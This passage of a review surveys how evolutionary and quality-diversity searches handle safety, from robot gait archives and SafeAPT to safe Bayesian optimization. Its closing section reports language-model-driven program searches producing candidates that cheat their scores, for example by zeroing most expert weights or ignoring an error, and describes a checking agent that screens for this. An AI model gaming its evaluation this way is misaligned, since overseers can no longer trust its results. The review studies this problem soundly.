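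Each gait lasted five seconds, so the two versions without recovery moved for about eight minutes in total before the robot left the ring. The filter alone extended the run only slightly. With recovery, the robot stayed inside long enough to fill a good archive, with or without the filter. The full method made fewer tests than the version with no model because it spent part of the two hours training its networks. Smith and colleagues see fewer tests as an advantage on a physical robot, since every test could damage it.

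Recovery therefore seems to have mattered more than prediction in this experiment. However, the study does not report how often the robot crossed into the ring, and the filter may have prevented many such crossings. The study's safety figure is closest to the time of the first violation, with the outer edge of the ring as the limit. Each run started with ten random gaits, before the robot had a model to filter them. These gaits took the robot out of the ring once across all the experiments. Smith and colleagues had restricted the robot's joints beforehand so that its legs could not hit its body and it was less likely to turn over.

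Smith and colleagues also tested the archives in use, which Lim and colleagues had not done. The robot made five attempts with each archive to cross a maze with known obstacles, choosing one gait after another from the archive. With the sparse archives from the two versions without recovery, it got stuck in corners and hit obstacles. With the archives from the other two versions, it reached the goal in fewer actions and less time. The published measures are actions and minutes, not collisions, so this is only indirect evidence about harm in deployment. The results do suggest one way that safety during a search could affect the safety of the archive. A violation that ends the search early leaves the robot with fewer gaits, and it may then have no safe one for its position.

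In 2015, Mouret and Clune ran a quality-diversity algorithm on a physical robot arm without a simulator. Smith and colleagues later believed that their own work was the first to do this on a physical robot.

### Evolutionary search when unsafe tests count

Kim and colleagues tested how safely two simpler evolutionary algorithms explore, comparing them with four methods that use a Gaussian process, including SafeOpt, which tests only candidates it can certify as safe. They ran each method 20 times, with 100 evaluations per run.

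One of the evolutionary algorithms ignored safety. The other was the same algorithm with a rule called violation avoidance, which Kaji, Ikeda and Kita proposed in 2009. Before testing a new candidate, the program finds the most similar candidate it has already tested. If that one was unsafe, the program discards the new candidate and generates another.

The harder of the two test problems was a landscape with four peaks, one in each corner region of a square. Any point lower than the safety threshold was unsafe. At the lower threshold setting, a safe ridge joined three of the peaks. At the higher setting, three quarters of the square was unsafe, and unsafe ground surrounded each peak.

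When the search began with ten safe seeds spread over two of the lower peaks, the evolutionary algorithms found better solutions than the Gaussian-process methods at the higher setting, but they also made more unsafe tests than all but one of those methods. SafeOpt hardly improved on its seeds because its estimate of the steepest slope came from the whole square, including the steep edges, which made it too cautious near the peaks.

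The evolutionary algorithms reached the highest peak even when it was an island, which a method that expands outwards from known safe points cannot do. The layout of the landscape probably helped them. The two lower peaks are at about (−2.9, 2.7) and (2.7, −2.9), and the highest is at (−2.9, −2.9). These algorithms make a child by taking each coordinate from one parent or the other, so one child in four from parents on the two lower peaks would land near the highest one, before any random changes. Few engineering problems are likely to have peaks that line up this way. When all the seeds were on a single isolated peak, none of the six methods found the highest one.

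Kim and colleagues then set the safety budget to zero, so that the first unsafe test ended a run. Two Gaussian-process methods that do not need to know the steepest slope now did best, while violation avoidance, previously among the best methods, fell far behind. On the other test problem, which had a single peak, only SafeOpt and a closely related method still made good progress.

Kim and colleagues explain that violation avoidance failed too early in its runs. This is hard to avoid because the rule rejects a candidate only if the nearest earlier one was unsafe, and no earlier candidate is unsafe until the first accident. So with a budget of zero, the rule never rejects anything, and the algorithm behaves exactly like the version that ignores safety.

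The benchmark measures safety during the search well, with a count of unsafe tests and a separate experiment on the first unsafe test. It does not measure the safety of solutions in use. A single number represents both performance and safety, so the best solution a search finds is automatically the safest. The benchmark therefore could not show a safe search that returns a dangerous result.

### Estimating the safe region from the tests

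A later evolutionary method in *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* does try to prevent the first accident. It draws its candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, which it gradually moves and reshapes towards better solutions. It also fits a Gaussian process to its recent safety readings and takes the steepest slope it finds as an estimate of how fast the reading can change. Around each recent safe candidate x, it then marks out a safe region with radius

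(h − s(x)) / L,

where h is the limit, s(x) is the reading and L is the estimated slope. Suppose the limit on a motor is 5 newton-metres, a tested gait reached 3, and L is 4 per unit of distance. Everything within half a unit of that gait counts as safe. If the search proposes a gait 0.8 units away, with no other safe gait nearby, the program pulls it back to 0.5.

The method also adjusts its estimate of the slope in response to unsafe results. If half of a batch is unsafe, it multiplies the estimate by about 3.2, which shrinks that radius from 0.5 to 0.16. It lowers the estimate again as safe batches follow.

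The experiments used four standard mathematical functions, with 5 or 20 variables, and 50 runs for each setting. In one experiment, half of the search space was unsafe, and each run had 1,000 evaluations. With 5 variables, the method made no unsafe evaluations in more than 75% of the runs. With 20 variables, it made some in early rounds on two functions, probably because it had too little data for a reliable estimate. Violation avoidance did little better than an algorithm with no protection.

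The second experiment allowed up to 50,000 evaluations with 5 variables and 200,000 with 20. The safety limit was that the first variable must not exceed zero. The median number of unsafe tests was zero on every function. The search was slower than the other methods on most functions, and on the worst one it needed almost twice as many evaluations.

In the best solution from this second experiment, the first variable is exactly zero, which is on the safety limit. This is harmless in a noise-free mathematical test, but if an engineer built such a design, the smallest manufacturing error could break the limit. The study measured evaluation harm carefully but did not examine how its solutions would behave under changed conditions.

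*Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to designs that consist of yes-or-no choices, such as which drugs to include in a combination. The distance between two designs is the number of choices on which they differ, so different designs are always at least 1 apart. If the estimated slope is too steep, every safe region has a radius of less than 1 and contains no untested designs, and the search gets stuck.

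Uchida and colleagues cap the estimate so that at least one known safe design always has a radius of 1 or more. The search can then always test designs that differ from that design by a single choice, even if the uncapped estimate would have marked them as unsafe. This keeps the search going but makes it slightly less safe.

They tested designs with 10, 25 and 50 choices, 25 times each, and stopped a run after 100 unsafe evaluations. When good designs were also safe, their method made no unsafe evaluations. Its one failure was on a 50-choice problem, where it ran out of evaluations before it found the best design. When better designs were closer to the safety limit, it found the best safe design, while the methods they compared it with used up all 100 unsafe evaluations. As in the earlier work, they assumed that readings had no noise and that unsafe evaluations still returned a reading. They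 counted violations during the search but did not study what happens when the designs are used.

### Building an archive in simulation, then choosing on the robot

Another approach uses two searches, as Cully and colleagues did for their damaged robot. The first runs in a simulator to fill the archive, and the second is a short search on the real robot to find a solution that works. Their method did not stop the robot from trying a gait that would damage it further.

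The first search removes nearly all evaluation harm but creates a risk of deployment harm, because the simulator may be wrong. The second search deals with that risk, but its trials on real hardware can bring back some of the evaluation harm.

Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016) made the second stage more cautious in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*. Their robot, the iCub, is a child-sized humanoid that costs around 250,000 euros, and it had to crawl as fast as possible after being damaged. They used MAP-Elites to build archives of about 1,500 ways of crawling with an intact robot. One feature was the total force of the robot's contacts with the ground, which they used to measure danger. Each archive therefore held both harsh and gentle gaits, and the second search began with an estimate of which gaits were harsh.

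In the second stage, the program chose gaits using Gardner and colleagues' formula, which multiplies the expected gain in speed by the probability that the gait is safe. After each trial, it updated its estimates of both. Papaspyros and colleagues compared this method with the original, which considers only speed, and with one that treats speed and force as two separate goals. The robot had 30 trials to recover from each of four injuries.

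About 29 of the 30 trials were unsafe with the original method, and more than 22 were unsafe with two goals. The safety-aware method had fewer than 10 unsafe trials for three of the injuries and 14 for the fourth. It also found the fastest safe gaits, although its lead was not statistically significant for the fourth injury.

This is one of the few studies with evidence on both kinds of safety. Papaspyros and colleagues counted the unsafe trials and also report that the best gaits the original method ended with were unsafe. A robot using those gaits would have kept damaging itself after it recovered. But the damaged robot was also simulated, so nobody has tested these figures on a real iCub. Even the improved method might have put a real robot through several dangerous falls or blows per recovery.

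### Trusting the archive's own safety scores

*SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) selects candidates for the archive by their safety. Each cell stands for a goal, such as the place where a robot arm should send a hockey puck. The program simulates every candidate under a range of conditions, for instance with more or less friction, and records its worst safety score. Each cell keeps the candidate whose worst score is best. The archive therefore holds the safest known way to reach each goal, and the user can choose a goal later without repeating the search.

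On the real robot, the program predicts each elite's safety from the simulated scores and corrects the predictions after every trial. It considers an elite only if

μ − κσ ≥ λ,

where μ is the predicted safety score, σ is its uncertainty, λ is the lowest acceptable score and κ sets the level of caution. Unlike the formula that Papaspyros and colleagues used, this rule never lets a large expected gain make up for a high risk.

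If the predictions are sound and κ is 2, the chance of a violation is at most 2.3% per trial. Over 20 independent trials, the chance of at least one violation could still reach 37%. A higher κ lowers the risk but may exclude the best solutions.

Kaushik and colleagues ran three tasks in simulation and then the hockey task on a real robot arm. The puck had to stay at least 10 centimetres from the edge of the table. The figures below are average violations per experiment. Simulated experiments had 20 trials each, and those on the real arm had 15.

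| Method | Asteroid lander | Reaching arm | Simulated hockey | Real hockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0.0 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.0 |
| Same archive, simulated safety scores never corrected | 2.20 | 0.93 | 15.73 | 4.4 |
| Archive built for only one set of conditions | 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.73 | 3.0 |
| No archive | 1.13 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.72 |

The second row comes closest in this literature to testing deployment harm. It shows what happens when a user trusts the safety scores of a simulated archive and picks elites by reward. In simulated hockey, nearly 80% of the trials broke the limit, although the program had chosen every elite for its safety. That figure doesn't measure how many elites were unsafe, because the method never learns from a violation and can keep choosing from the same dangerous part of the archive.

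On the real arm, the method with no archive had fewer violations than either method that used an archive but not all of SafeAPT's precautions. An archive from a simulator can therefore make a robot less safe, because it contains high-performing solutions with misleading safety records. However, the caution of the method with no archive lowered its performance. Its best reward before its first violation averaged 0.43 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.97 for SafeAPT.

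SafeAPT had no violations on the real arm in eight experiments, or 120 trials. If the trials were independent, this rules out a violation rate above about 2.5%, by the earlier formula. Kaushik and colleagues measured violations during the second search and the reward of the solution it found. They did not then run that solution many times, so its long-run violation rate is unknown.

### An archive that lasts for one decision

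*Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) uses its archive only to choose the next action, so the archive never reaches a user. Before each action, the program runs MAP-Elites on small controllers, testing them in a learned model of the machine. Each cell keeps the controller with the fewest predicted unsafe steps, and reward is used only to break ties. The program then takes the best controller's first action and starts again with an empty archive.

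In the experiments by Paolo and colleagues, tests inside the model are harmless, and real violations come only from acting on the archive. They measured the share of time that the machine, a simulated pendulum, spent in a forbidden area. With a double pendulum, the share was 25.6% for ordinary MAP-Elites and 1.1% for the safe version, which received about a quarter less reward. With a single pendulum, the shares were 3.0% and 0.6%, and the safe version received more reward, probably because the forbidden area kept it from wasting effort on a worse route.

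In the first 15% of training with the double pendulum, the safe version was in the forbidden area 2.5% of the time, more than twice its overall figure, because its model was still poor. For ordinary MAP-Elites, the early figure was less than half the overall one, presumably because it had not yet learned to swing high enough to reach the forbidden area.

These measure safety during the search, since the machine is learning throughout. Each archive lasts for a single action, so there is no final archive to assess.

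### What researchers measured in 2025 and 2026

No quality-diversity paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to count unsafe evaluations, but some related work does. *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (2025) compares an evolutionary method with a safe form of Bayesian optimization on two simulated control tasks. On a swing-up task, 89% of the settings that the evolutionary method tried satisfied the constraints, compared with 100% for the safe method. On a task in which a car had to follow another at a safe distance, the figures were 67% and 90%. The safe method also found better settings on both tasks. The comparison covers safety during the tests, not in later use.

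Other researchers check only whether the output of the search is safe. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), an evolutionary search trains a very small neural network on a fixed set of scenarios. The program then uses a statistical test to find scenarios in which the finished network is unsafe. If it finds any, it adds them to the set and restarts the search. A network that passes is safe across the range of scenarios considered, with a stated confidence and margin of error, but this guarantee doesn't cover the search itself.

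*SEVI* (2026) has figures for both training and the final policy, though it uses reinforcement learning instead of evolution. A real robot practised plugging in a USB connector for three hours while the researchers counted every unsafe event. They then ran the final policy 50 times and scored it for success. Over three repetitions, the new method averaged 15 unsafe events in training and an 83% success rate afterwards, compared with 35 unsafe events and 68% for an existing method. The success rate does not replace a count of unsafe events during use, because a policy can complete a task after an unsafe movement or fail it harmlessly.

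Searches that use language models to write programs have grown quickly, and the researchers who run them worry mostly about candidates that cheat. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes several. One program, meant to balance the load between the "experts" of a large AI model (sub-networks that each handle part of the work), scored well by giving zero weight to 97% of them. Another ignored the error that should have stopped it when a memory limit was undefined. Cheating was more frequent and subtler when the language model could rewrite whole files. The paper gives examples but no rate for the search as a whole, and a program that cheats on its score has not necessarily harmed anything.

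Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), has a second agent read the code of each candidate that passes its evaluation. If this agent suspects cheating, the candidate cannot become a parent. This keeps later generations from inheriting its code, but the candidate has already run by the time the agent reads it.

The most relevant recent study is *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), on agents that improve their own programs over many generations. A program may pass its safety tests and enter the archive, but later changes to what needs authorization may make it unsafe to reuse without changing its old score. A fixed archive of gaits doesn't have this problem. In one set of experiments, choosing by the old scores kept the same unsafe programs in 22 of 48 search histories, even though every affected archive also contained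 a correct alternative.

The main problem in those 22 cases was an outdated rule for choosing, since the archive contained a safe choice. A user could have avoided the unsafe programs by retesting the archive under the current requirements, although on a live system those tests would carry their own risk. The study also notes that a correct final program does not show that the earlier generations ran safely.
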